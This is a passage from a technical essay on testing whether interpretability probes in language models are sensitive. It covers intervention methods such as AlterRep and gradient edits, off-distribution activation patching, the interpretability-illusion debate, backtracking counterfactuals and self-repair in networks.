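- More reliable methods had a greater effect on BERT's behaviour. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6 percent of the time, and at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost always.
- The non-linear gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear method AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.
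- Removal was far less reliable than setting the opposite value.

The second conclusion needs some qualification. The gradient methods affected BERT's verbs most at settings stronger than their most reliable ones, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped. A large effect on behaviour is therefore mainly a sign of completeness, and the intervention that produces it can also do a lot of damage to other properties.

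The third matters most for testing a probe, because an edit in the final layer leaves the network almost nothing to compute before the probe reads. AlterRep's high score of 0.83 comes from edits in that layer. For edits in an early layer, the gradient methods seem better, at least in BERT. FGSM and PGD in layer 4 had the highest reliability of any method in any layer.

Canby and colleagues suggest an explanation for the fourth. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so no ordinary activation resembles one from which number has been removed. The validation probe was not trained on such activations, so there is little reason to expect it to split its prediction evenly between singular and plural. Removal may therefore get low completeness because the edit fails, the validation probe fails, or the goal of removing number makes little sense.

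Selectivity is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures damage to only one other property. Only about 17 percent of the test sentences had a noun of that kind. An edit could change a sentence's tense or topic without affecting the score.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, later used the same measures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is far larger than BERT, and on the small Pythia-70M. On the same type of sentence, AlterRep's reliability on Llama was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD, which matches the final-layer result for BERT. On Pythia the order reversed, with AlterRep at 0.49 and both gradient methods at 0.61. The advantage of linear edits in the final layer therefore depends on the model. They edited only the final layer and included no removal methods, so their experiment can't confirm what Canby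 and colleagues found about earlier layers or removal.

### Who validates the validation probe?

We test whether a probe's reading is sensitive by changing the property inside the network. Canby and colleagues use a second probe to check that the change worked. But the second probe's reading is good evidence only if it would have been different had the change failed, which is the same sensitivity we wanted to test in the first probe. Checking the second probe with a third would raise the same problem.

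Separate training data don't remove this circularity, because all the data may contain the same misleading cue. Suppose a researcher splits a set of affirmative statements into three parts and fits an editing probe, a validation probe and the truth probe under test on one part each. All three might rely mainly on t_P, the truth direction that reverses in negated statements. An edit that reversed only t_P would then flip all three probes' readings. Completeness would be close to 1 and the tested probe would look sensitive, even though the edit left t_G, the general truth direction, unchanged.

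The proof about the probe's own site also makes perfect completeness less impressive, because Canby and colleagues' validation probes read the same activation that the edit changes. If a linear edit moves the activation a distance d along a direction v, the score of a linear validation probe with weights w₂ changes by d(w₂·v). If both directions come from probes for the same property, w₂ may well point nearly the same way as v, and the score then moves almost by construction. Canby and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern, since INLP and RLACE appeared more complete when measured with linear validation probes than with non-linear ones.

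Khorasani and colleagues propose a method that needs no editing probe. It moves the activation in whatever direction raises the logit of one verb, such as "are", and lowers that of another, such as "is". This solves only half of the problem, because validation probes still produced the method's reliability scores, which were 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia on the Wikipedia sentences.

Testing the validation probe on rewritten inputs first can at least partly remove the circularity, because the labels there come from the text rather than from another probe. A validation probe for truth should read both affirmative and negated statements correctly, and its reading should stay the same when only the wording changes. A probe that relied on t_P would fail this test. The remaining assumption is that a probe that works on ordinary activations will also work on edited ones, which is much weaker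 than assuming that it works at all.

Copying an activation from a source run similarly reduces the need for a probe to identify the inserted value, because the researcher knows which statement the activation came from and can test the network on that statement separately. The copied subspace may still not contain the property, which is why the entailment result in BERT needed a second search.

The model's answers are useful independent evidence if the researcher predicts them in advance and they depend on the property in different ways. After an edit that should make the subject plural, the model should prefer "are" to "is", "were" to "was" and "themselves" to "itself", and its choice of tense should stay the same. A single worse answer could come from general damage to the model, but such damage is unlikely to produce the whole pattern.

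An intervention can also lower a probe's accuracy without lowering the model's own. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences where the answer depends on just two features. One is the relation between two swapped phrases, such as whether one is more general than the other. In one model, INLP reduced a probe's accuracy for this feature from about 81 to 40 percent, close to guessing the most common class, but the model's accuracy on the task stayed at about 80 percent. Removing both features together made no real difference either. Removing the correct answer itself lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points in this model, though by 16.5 in another.

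Judging by the probes alone, the edit had removed both features. If it had, the unchanged task accuracy would mean that the model needed neither. Rozanova and colleagues think it more likely that INLP deleted too little, since it removed only a few directions from a very large space. The usual control, deleting the same number of random directions, couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it had no effect either.

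Researchers can also calibrate their methods on small networks for which they know the correct result of every edit. Emneby and colleagues used a transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. At each step, an ideal predictor assigns a probability to each state, and these probabilities determine the correct prediction. An ordinary least squares probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly on held-out sequences, but steering the network with that probe had virtually no effect on its predictions. A validation probe fitted the same way could therefore indicate that an edit had succeeded when the network was still computing with the old values.

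## When a patched state is not one the network would produce

Patching can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, because the patched activation combines parts of two others and there may be no input that produces that combination. Sensitivity concerns what a probe would have returned if the property had been different. If the network would not have been in the patched state in any of those cases, the probe's reading there isn't evidence about its sensitivity. For a similar reason, philosophers don't count the possibility that someone is a brain in a vat against their belief that there is a tree in the garden.

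An off-distribution state can make a good probe seem insensitive, because the probe may return nonsense on an activation unlike any it was fitted to. It can also make a useless probe seem sensitive if the patch sets off a computation that never happens on ordinary inputs.

### How easily patches leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove that copying coordinates between natural activations (those the network computes on ordinary inputs) can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the activations for false statements fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them at the edge, a source at c + (r, 0) and a target at c + (0, r). Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

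√(r² + r²) = √2 r ≈ 1.41r

Both original activations came from false statements, but the patched one lies well outside the region for false statements. Among convex regions, only a box whose sides line up with the copied coordinates guarantees that patching two activations from inside it gives another inside it. Rotating the coordinates first, as distributed alignment search does, doesn't help with a disc, because the region is still a disc after the rotation.

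Grant and colleagues also measured how far patched activations diverge from natural ones under three kinds of intervention. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. The second replaces an activation with a version that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds from a small number of features. The third is Boundless DAS. The measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, the distance between patched and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues add that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

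### When the divergence does harm

Some divergences don't change anything the network computes later. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. More generally, v is harmless with respect to a later computation ψ if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural activation h under consideration.

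A pernicious divergence, in their terms, activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. In one example, a unit computes a + b − c − d from an activation (a, b, c, d) and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now classifies the activation as A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that is never active for real members of A.

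The damage can also go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues add a context input to the example. The network classifies the patched state as A when this input is low, but switches to a third class, C, when it is between 0.75 and 1. This switch would not happen with a natural activation, and an experimenter who tried only low values would miss it.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. They are mainly interested in the network's behaviour, so their ψ usually leads to its output. To test a probe, we should instead let ψ be the computation from the patched site to the probe's score, because a divergence that is harmless to the output can still change that score.

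In this example, the small probe has w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0, and the rest of the network uses only the activation's first entry. Natural values of the second entry lie between 0 and 1. The activation (0.3, 0.9) scores −0.8, which the probe reads as "true". If an upstream patch turns it into (0.3, −0.5), the score becomes 0.6 and the reading changes to "false". The network's answer stays the same, so someone who checked only the answer would see nothing wrong. But the reading changed because the patch gave the second entry a value it never naturally takes, so the change is not evidence that the probe is sensitive.

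Probes fitted by ordinary least squares are especially vulnerable to this because they put large weights on low-variance directions. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, the variance of the activations was about 10⁻⁸ along the least squares probe's directions and about 5 along those of a well-chosen ridge probe. A patching error of 0.001 would be negligible along the ridge probe's directions but roughly ten times the standard deviation along the least squares probe's directions.

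Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure for deciding whether a divergence is harmless. The tester finds the natural activations closest to the patched one, computes the main directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the patched activation that lies outside those directions. The tester then adds this part to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes. The procedure is easy to adapt to probes by checking the probe's score instead. It covers only the contexts that the tester tries, so it can miss delayed effects like the switch to class C.

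Researchers can also search for subspaces that cause less divergence. Grant and colleagues penalize the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. On a small artificial task, training with this penalty alone instead of the usual objective cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99 percent. They caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

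### An effect that neither part produces alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way for a patch to mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), then computes its output as

0 × (first entry) + 2 × (second entry) + 1 × (third entry) = x

The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third entry carries the input to the output.

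Let the target input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the first entry gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, the same as before. Patching only the second entry copies a 0 over a 0, so the output is again 1. Now patch along the sum of these two directions, which has the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's component along v exceeds the target's by 4/√2, and adding that multiple of v to the target gives

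(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The source and target differ in the first entry, and the patch added part of that difference to the second entry, where it could affect the output.

Suppose a later unit copies the second entry, and a probe reads that unit. The unit is 0 on every natural input, so the probe always gives the same reading. The patch sets the unit to 2 and may well flip the reading, which would make the probe look sensitive even though its reading never changes on natural inputs. Controls wouldn't expose the mistake, because a control source with the same input as the target has the same component along v, so patching from it changes nothing.

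Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In a typical sentence from the task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which name came first. They searched layer 8's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each token position separately, and the residual stream at the same layer, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is what a successful patch should achieve.

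| What was patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its (presumed) disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the rest of the network provably cannot use, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream showed no such discrepancy. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which makes it unlikely that the original direction reflected something the MLP had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where nothing from earlier layers at that token can bypass the patch.

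### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". The group, which includes developers of distributed alignment search, regards these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that it is normal for activations to vary in directions that the next layer cannot use, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

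Their main example is the third entry in the copying network. Only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of (0, 0, 1) in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so (0, 0, 1) loses 80 percent of its effect and would count as an illusion, even though everyone agrees that the third entry carries the input.

That figure depends on the vector's length. With the same shortening, the misleading direction loses 60 percent. If we rescale the shortened vectors to length 1, the loss disappears and both patches move the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. With or without rescaling, removing the disconnected part doesn't distinguish the misleading direction in this network, so they are right that the test is unreliable there. However, the network has only one output,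 and the result in GPT-2 doesn't depend on this test alone.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so shifting the preference nearly halfway is significant for a single component. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the fitting may have found nothing more general than a way to return the source's answer.

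No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), so we can't use a reading there to learn what the probe would have returned for a different input. This is true even if the dormant direction is a real part of the network's structure, so we don't need to decide whether the effect is an illusion to test sensitivity. An off-distribution patch can still be acceptable, though. Patching the third entry alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but its only unnatural feature is the mismatch between the third entry and the first. That mismatch is harmless for a probe whose score doesn't depend on the first entry.

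### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and comes largely from the training objective.

They explain this by dividing the difference between the source and target activations into perpendicular parts. The effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others combine to have the opposite effect. Suppose the activations differ by (1, 0) and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either entry. Patching the whole activation then raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second entry, which the change of input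 did not affect. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes the output by the remaining −0.207. If the output instead depends only on the second entry, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the two entries still raises the output by 0.5. That direction again combines a disconnected direction, the first entry, with a dormant one, the second.

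Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They first patched the last layer's activation at the last token, from which the model computes its answer. Replacing this whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Call that effect T. They then trained distributed alignment search to find a single direction, starting from the same initial directions each time but varying the objective:

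| Objective | What training rewards | Effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The highest possible probability for the source's answer | Median of 1.64T to 3.00T, depending on the model |
| Matching the source's distribution | The same probabilities for all next tokens as in the source run | Median of 0.91T to 1.06T, depending on the model |
| Squared error | An effect of T on each pair | Typically within about 3 percent of T |

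Cross-entropy, the usual objective, produced an effect above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Patching the whole activation can only produce T, so the excess reflects the objective more than what the network normally does.

Inside the network, they compared patches at 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. In one example, where a model judged whether a film review was positive, patching the whole activation at the review's verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction changed the answer even though patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these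 effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one token position draws on another. Holding the attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58 percent of the total excess but preserved 90 percent of the total effect of whole-activation patches. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect at each site, most of the excess disappeared.

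These experiments measured answers rather than probe readings, but the same sum applies to a probe's score. A subspace trained to change the answer as much as possible may therefore also exaggerate the change in the score. A tester who learns a subspace before testing a probe should train it to match the effect of patching the whole activation, not to maximize the effect.

### Checks a tester can run

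The tester needs to compare patched activations with those the network produces on other inputs, not only with the activations before the patch. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan routes, reports that its strongest interventions made activations 16 percent longer and moved them by about half their original length. These figures measure the size of the change, but don't show whether some other input would have produced the patched activations.

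Mahalanobis distance is better suited to this, because it measures how far a point is from the average relative to the natural variation in each direction:

D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

Here h′ is the patched activation, μ is the average natural activation and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the entries of natural activations vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the patched activation is 0.5 and 0.1 away from their averages. The ordinary distance is only 0.51, but D is about 10. Computing D for held-out natural activations shows which values are normal. The tester should measure D at the probe's site as well as at the patched one, since the layers in between may enlarge a small divergence.

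This check can miss a state that lies between two clusters. If the activations for true and false statements form separate groups, a point halfway between them may be close to the overall average and yet never occur. It helps to compare the patched activation only with natural activations that have the intended property. Distance also doesn't show whether a divergence matters. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that labels a distant state harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if the effect is large. But the software measures the effect on a reward model's score, so it could label a patch harmless even though the patch had flipped a probe's reading. It could also label a patch pernicious when a large effect is what the patch should produce.

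A tester can check a learned-subspace patch by also patching the whole activation at the same site. Suppose the learned patch moves the probe's score from −0.8 to 0.9, while the whole-activation patch moves it only to −0.1. With a threshold of 0, the reading flips only under the learned patch, and the tester should not count that flip as evidence of sensitivity. The same check would expose the stuck probe in the copying network. The whole activation from the source is (5, 0, 5), so patching it in leaves the later unit at 0 and the reading unchanged. Comparing the network's outputs would not expose the probe, because both patches give 5.

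Patching the whole activation is an imperfect standard. Like any patch, it also carries over differences in other properties. Each patched vector is natural on its own, but its combination with activations from a different sentence may not be. In one model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching whole activations at two words had about 120 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input. A learned direction isn't necessarily wrong if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, since this was also true of the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful.

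The tester can add a random vector of the same length as the patch's change and check how often the reading flips. If it flips nearly as often as it does under the patch, the probe is responding to disturbance in general. A low rate is weak evidence against this, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. If the patch and the probe are at the same site, the random vector moves the score about a sixtieth as far as an equal change along the probe's own direction. A stricter test uses the difference between two natural activations that share the property, rescaled to the same length. Neither test detects a combination of disconnected and dormant directions, which random vectors are very unlikely to reproduce.

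**Reserved pairs.** A learned subspace can be tested on source and target pairs that were not used in the search. This catches directions that work only for particular names or facts, such as those Wu and colleagues suspected, but it doesn't catch an error that all pairs share. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and the effect remained. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found an excess on new prompts from one benchmark, in 223 of the 224 cases where one was possible.

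Sometimes these checks show that the patch itself failed, so its result is not evidence for or against the probe. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) classes a result as "instrument failure", rather than as a finding about the network, if a substitution disturbs something it should have left alone or if there is no positive control to show that the test can detect an effect. Someone testing a probe could do the same for each pair, using limits fixed in advance, and report how many pairs failed, because a flip rate of 90 percent is much weaker evidence if only 20 of 200 pairs passed the checks.

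## When the two tests of sensitivity disagree

A probe's reading can change when a researcher rewrites the input but stay the same when the researcher patches the network, or the other way round. Sometimes one of the experiments has gone wrong, because the network did not register the rewrite or because the patch produced a state that never occurs naturally. But the tests can also disagree when both have worked, because they interpret "if the property had been different" differently. Rewriting changes the input and lets the network process it normally, while patching keeps the original input and overrides some of the network's activations partway through.

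### Two ways for things to have been different

Ordinary conversation has the same ambiguity. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help. Lewis thinks either answer can be right in a suitable context, but we can't give both at once.

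Someone who concludes that Jack would help is backtracking, which means explaining an imagined change by changing what came before it. Lewis thinks we don't normally do this. We keep the past as it was until shortly before the imagined event, then suppose a "miracle", a tiny violation of the actual laws of nature that lets the event happen. To imagine Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button, for instance, we might suppose that a few extra neurons fired in his brain. If we kept the laws intact in a deterministic world, any difference now would require differences throughout the past.

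Activation patching is a small miracle in almost exactly Lewis's sense. The text and the computation in the layers before the patch stay the same, but one vector takes a value that the weights would not have given it. Rewriting the input is the backtracking alternative, because the network follows its weights throughout and any difference in layer 10 must come from different text. Backtracking also requires changing much less of the past here than in Lewis's world, because a network's past goes back only as far as its prompt.

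Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that, in many ordinary cases, Lewis's analysis fails to imply that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. This objection doesn't apply to patching, because a network computes its layers in a fixed order and a patch in layer 10 cannot change what layer 9 has already computed.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, state the difference mathematically. Their causal models have background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, whose values follow from equations. An interventional counterfactual keeps the background values and replaces an equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations and changes the background values. In their example, the equations are

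X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

and X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, so the background values U_X, U_Y and U_Z must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene and set Y to 3, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we backtrack, something in the background has to account for the new value of Y. Raising U_Y to 2 again makes Z equal to 3. But raising U_X to 2 instead makes X equal to 2 as well, and Z is then 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Raising both by a half gives 3.5.

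The two methods agree when the change enters only at Y, but disagree when whatever changed Y also affects Z by another route, as X does. A prompt usually affects a probe's reading by many routes, and a patch typically alters only some of them.

Backtracking doesn't give a unique answer in this example, so von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution to define which background values count as close alternatives. An experimenter makes the same kind of choice when deciding which rewrites change as little as possible. Backtracking may also give no answer. If the equation is Y = X, no background values can make Y and X differ, but an intervention can.

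### The two tests on Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, concerns whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

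Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on the internals of language models. A probe's accuracy belongs on the rung for association. Rewriting prompts and patching activations both belong on the rung for intervention, because the experimenter sets the prompt or the activation. A rewrite is an intervention on the prompt, but a backtracking explanation of any change inside the network. Both methods also have a version on the top rung, which concerns one specific run. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as asserting more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

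Whether a single reading is sensitive is a counterfactual question, which puts it on the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, make the change, and compute the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

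For a deterministic network, part of this gap is easy to close. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats one pass through a network as a causal model whose only background variable is the prompt. The researcher knows the prompt and the weights, so they don't have to infer any background conditions. Rerunning the network with the patch therefore shows what the probe would have returned in that same run if the patched vector had held those numbers. We can't rerun yesterday's events to answer the same kind of question about Jim and Jack.

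But the person relying on the probe wants to know what the reading would have been if, for example, the network had held the statement to be true instead of false. To answer that, a researcher has to argue that putting those numbers in that place amounts to the network's holding the statement true, and no amount of rerunning can establish this. Joshi and colleagues include among their open research questions when patching a transformer gives the same answer as a proper counterfactual.

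### A network with two copies

A tiny network shows how both tests can work and still disagree. Its input is 0 or 1. It makes two copies of the input, m and c, then outputs m and never uses c. Probe A computes 0.2m + 0.8c, and probe B computes 0.8m + 0.2c. Each probe reads "1" if its score is above 0.5 and "0" otherwise.

| Change | m | c | Network's answer | Probe A's score | Probe B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
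| None (input is 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input changed to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| m patched to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c patched to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Changing the input flips both probes' readings, so someone who tested only with different inputs could not tell the probes apart. Patching m changes the network's answer to 0, as it should, and flips probe B's reading, but probe A's reading stays at 0.8. Patching c flips probe A's reading, but the network's answer stays at 1.

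More inputs would not help. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two causal models produce the same values for every background setting, they have the same backtracking counterfactuals. Suppose we rewire the network so that it copies c from m instead of from the input. Every input still gives the same m, c and answer, but patching m to 0 now changes c as well, and probe A's score falls to 0. We can tell whether c is copied from m or directly from the input only by intervening.

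An older puzzle in philosophy has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered. But *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that if the closest state in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle stays whole and Billy's throw counts as a cause. Similarly, whether probe A's reading would have changed if m had been 0 depends on whether c changes along with m.

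If the claim is that m is 1, one could defend probe A's reading as sensitive with Roush's example of a cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and takes its place. We ignore that possibility because it is so improbable. No input to this network can make m and c differ, so a patched state with m at 0 and c at 1 seems even more remote than the ray.

That defence depends on knowing every input the network might receive. If the network also accepts a second input, a correction, that sets m to 0 and leaves c alone, an ordinary user can produce the state that previously required a patch, and probe A will return "1" while the network answers 0. In a real language model, a passage in the prompt or an instruction might act as the correction. Researchers can seldom rule this out, so when a valid patch leaves a reading unchanged, they should look for ordinary inputs that have the same effect as the patch.

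Patching one copy at a time can make both seem irrelevant. If a third probe computes 0.6m + 0.6c, patching either copy alone leaves the score at 0.6 and the reading at "1", but patching both gives 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that researchers who rely on counterfactual interventions systematically miss causes in cases of such overdetermination, where either copy alone is enough to produce the reading. It also warns that A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. So even if a patch changes an intermediate layer and that layer affects the probe, a researcher still has to check whether the patch changes the reading.

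### Four possible results and what to try next

Researchers should record the results pair by pair, because the overall rates don't show how often the tests disagree. If a probe reads 200 statements correctly and its reading changes for 180 of the rewrites and 150 of the patches, the tests could disagree on anywhere from 30 to 70 statements.

| Rewritten input | Patch | Rival explanations | Next experiment |
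|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | The reading follows the property, or it follows a cue that both changes carried over. | Change the cue and keep the property, once by rewriting and once by patching. |
| Flips | Stays | The probe reads another copy or a cue in the text, the patch missed the information, or later layers restored it. | Check whether the network's answer changed. Then patch several sites together and, separately, hold later layers fixed. |
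| Stays | Flips | The network did not register the rewrite, the rewrite was faulty, or the patch created an unnatural state. | Ask the network about the rewritten statement, and compare the patch with one that copies the whole activation. |
| Stays | Stays | The probe reads something else, or neither change altered the property. | Look for a change that alters the network's answer in the expected way, then repeat both tests with it. |

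If the two tests share a flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, the probe for whether a city and country match would probably pass both tests if each only swapped one country for another. Both tests therefore need controls, such as negated sentences.

When only the patch flips the reading, the probe may be working well. Suppose a network has never learned that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and represents the claim as true for any of the country's large cities. A researcher changes "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" to name Bobo-Dioulasso instead. The network still represents the statement as true, and the probe still returns "true". The researcher then patches in part of the activation from a statement that the network represents as false, and the reading changes. The probe has correctly followed the network's state in both tests, and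 fails only as a way to find out facts about Burkina Faso.

Results are hardest to interpret when the probe fails both tests. If the network's answers stayed the same in both, there is no sign that either change affected the property, so the tests are uninformative. If the answers changed as expected in both tests but the probe's reading did not, the probe is very likely reading something other than the property.

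### Self-repair and the grandmother

One of the causes listed in the table can make a patch seem to fail even when it reached the right place. Researchers often study part of a network by ablating it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with something uninformative. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

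Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when an individual attention head, one of the separate units that make up an attention layer, is ablated. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so one can calculate its direct contribution to the logit of the correct next word. If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes overcorrecting.

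Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions grow. If this rescaling increases them by 2 percent, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss of a contribution of 0.5.

The same accounting works for a probe, and is even simpler if the probe reads the residual stream before normalisation. The activation h is then a sum of earlier components' outputs, so w·h is a sum of their contributions to the probe's score. Suppose a patch changes one component's contribution from 1.2 to −0.8, a direct change of −2.0. If the score falls by only 0.5, later components have added back 1.5, and the probe's reading may well stay the same.

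This resembles the grandmother in Nozick's case, whose family would have told her that her grandson was well if he had been ill. In both cases, when the original source changes, something else keeps the result the same. Nozick's remedy is to hold the method fixed. A researcher could imitate this by freezing the later components at their pre-patch values, much as Rushing and Nanda did to separate the repair due to normalisation from other kinds. In the patching example, the score would then fall by the full 2.0.

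However, the comparison fails in two ways. First, the grandmother's family is a new source of information, whereas the later layers were already part of the probe's method, which includes the network that computes the activation. Freezing them therefore changes the method. Second, the grandson in the imagined case really is ill, so her belief that he is well would be false. But if later layers have restored the information, the network may be back in its original state, in which case an unchanged reading is correct and shouldn't count as insensitivity.

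Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that nothing steps in at all. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by degrees, using a dose λ that is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

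E = a + γλ

For example, let a be 0.1 and γ be −0.4. In the ordinary run the component contributes −0.3, so it slightly opposes the verdict. With the core's signal removed it contributes 0.1, and with the signal reversed it contributes 0.5. Someone who compared only the ordinary and ablated runs would think the component had changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal, although the same rule describes all three runs. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ counterweights. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses within the range fairly well.

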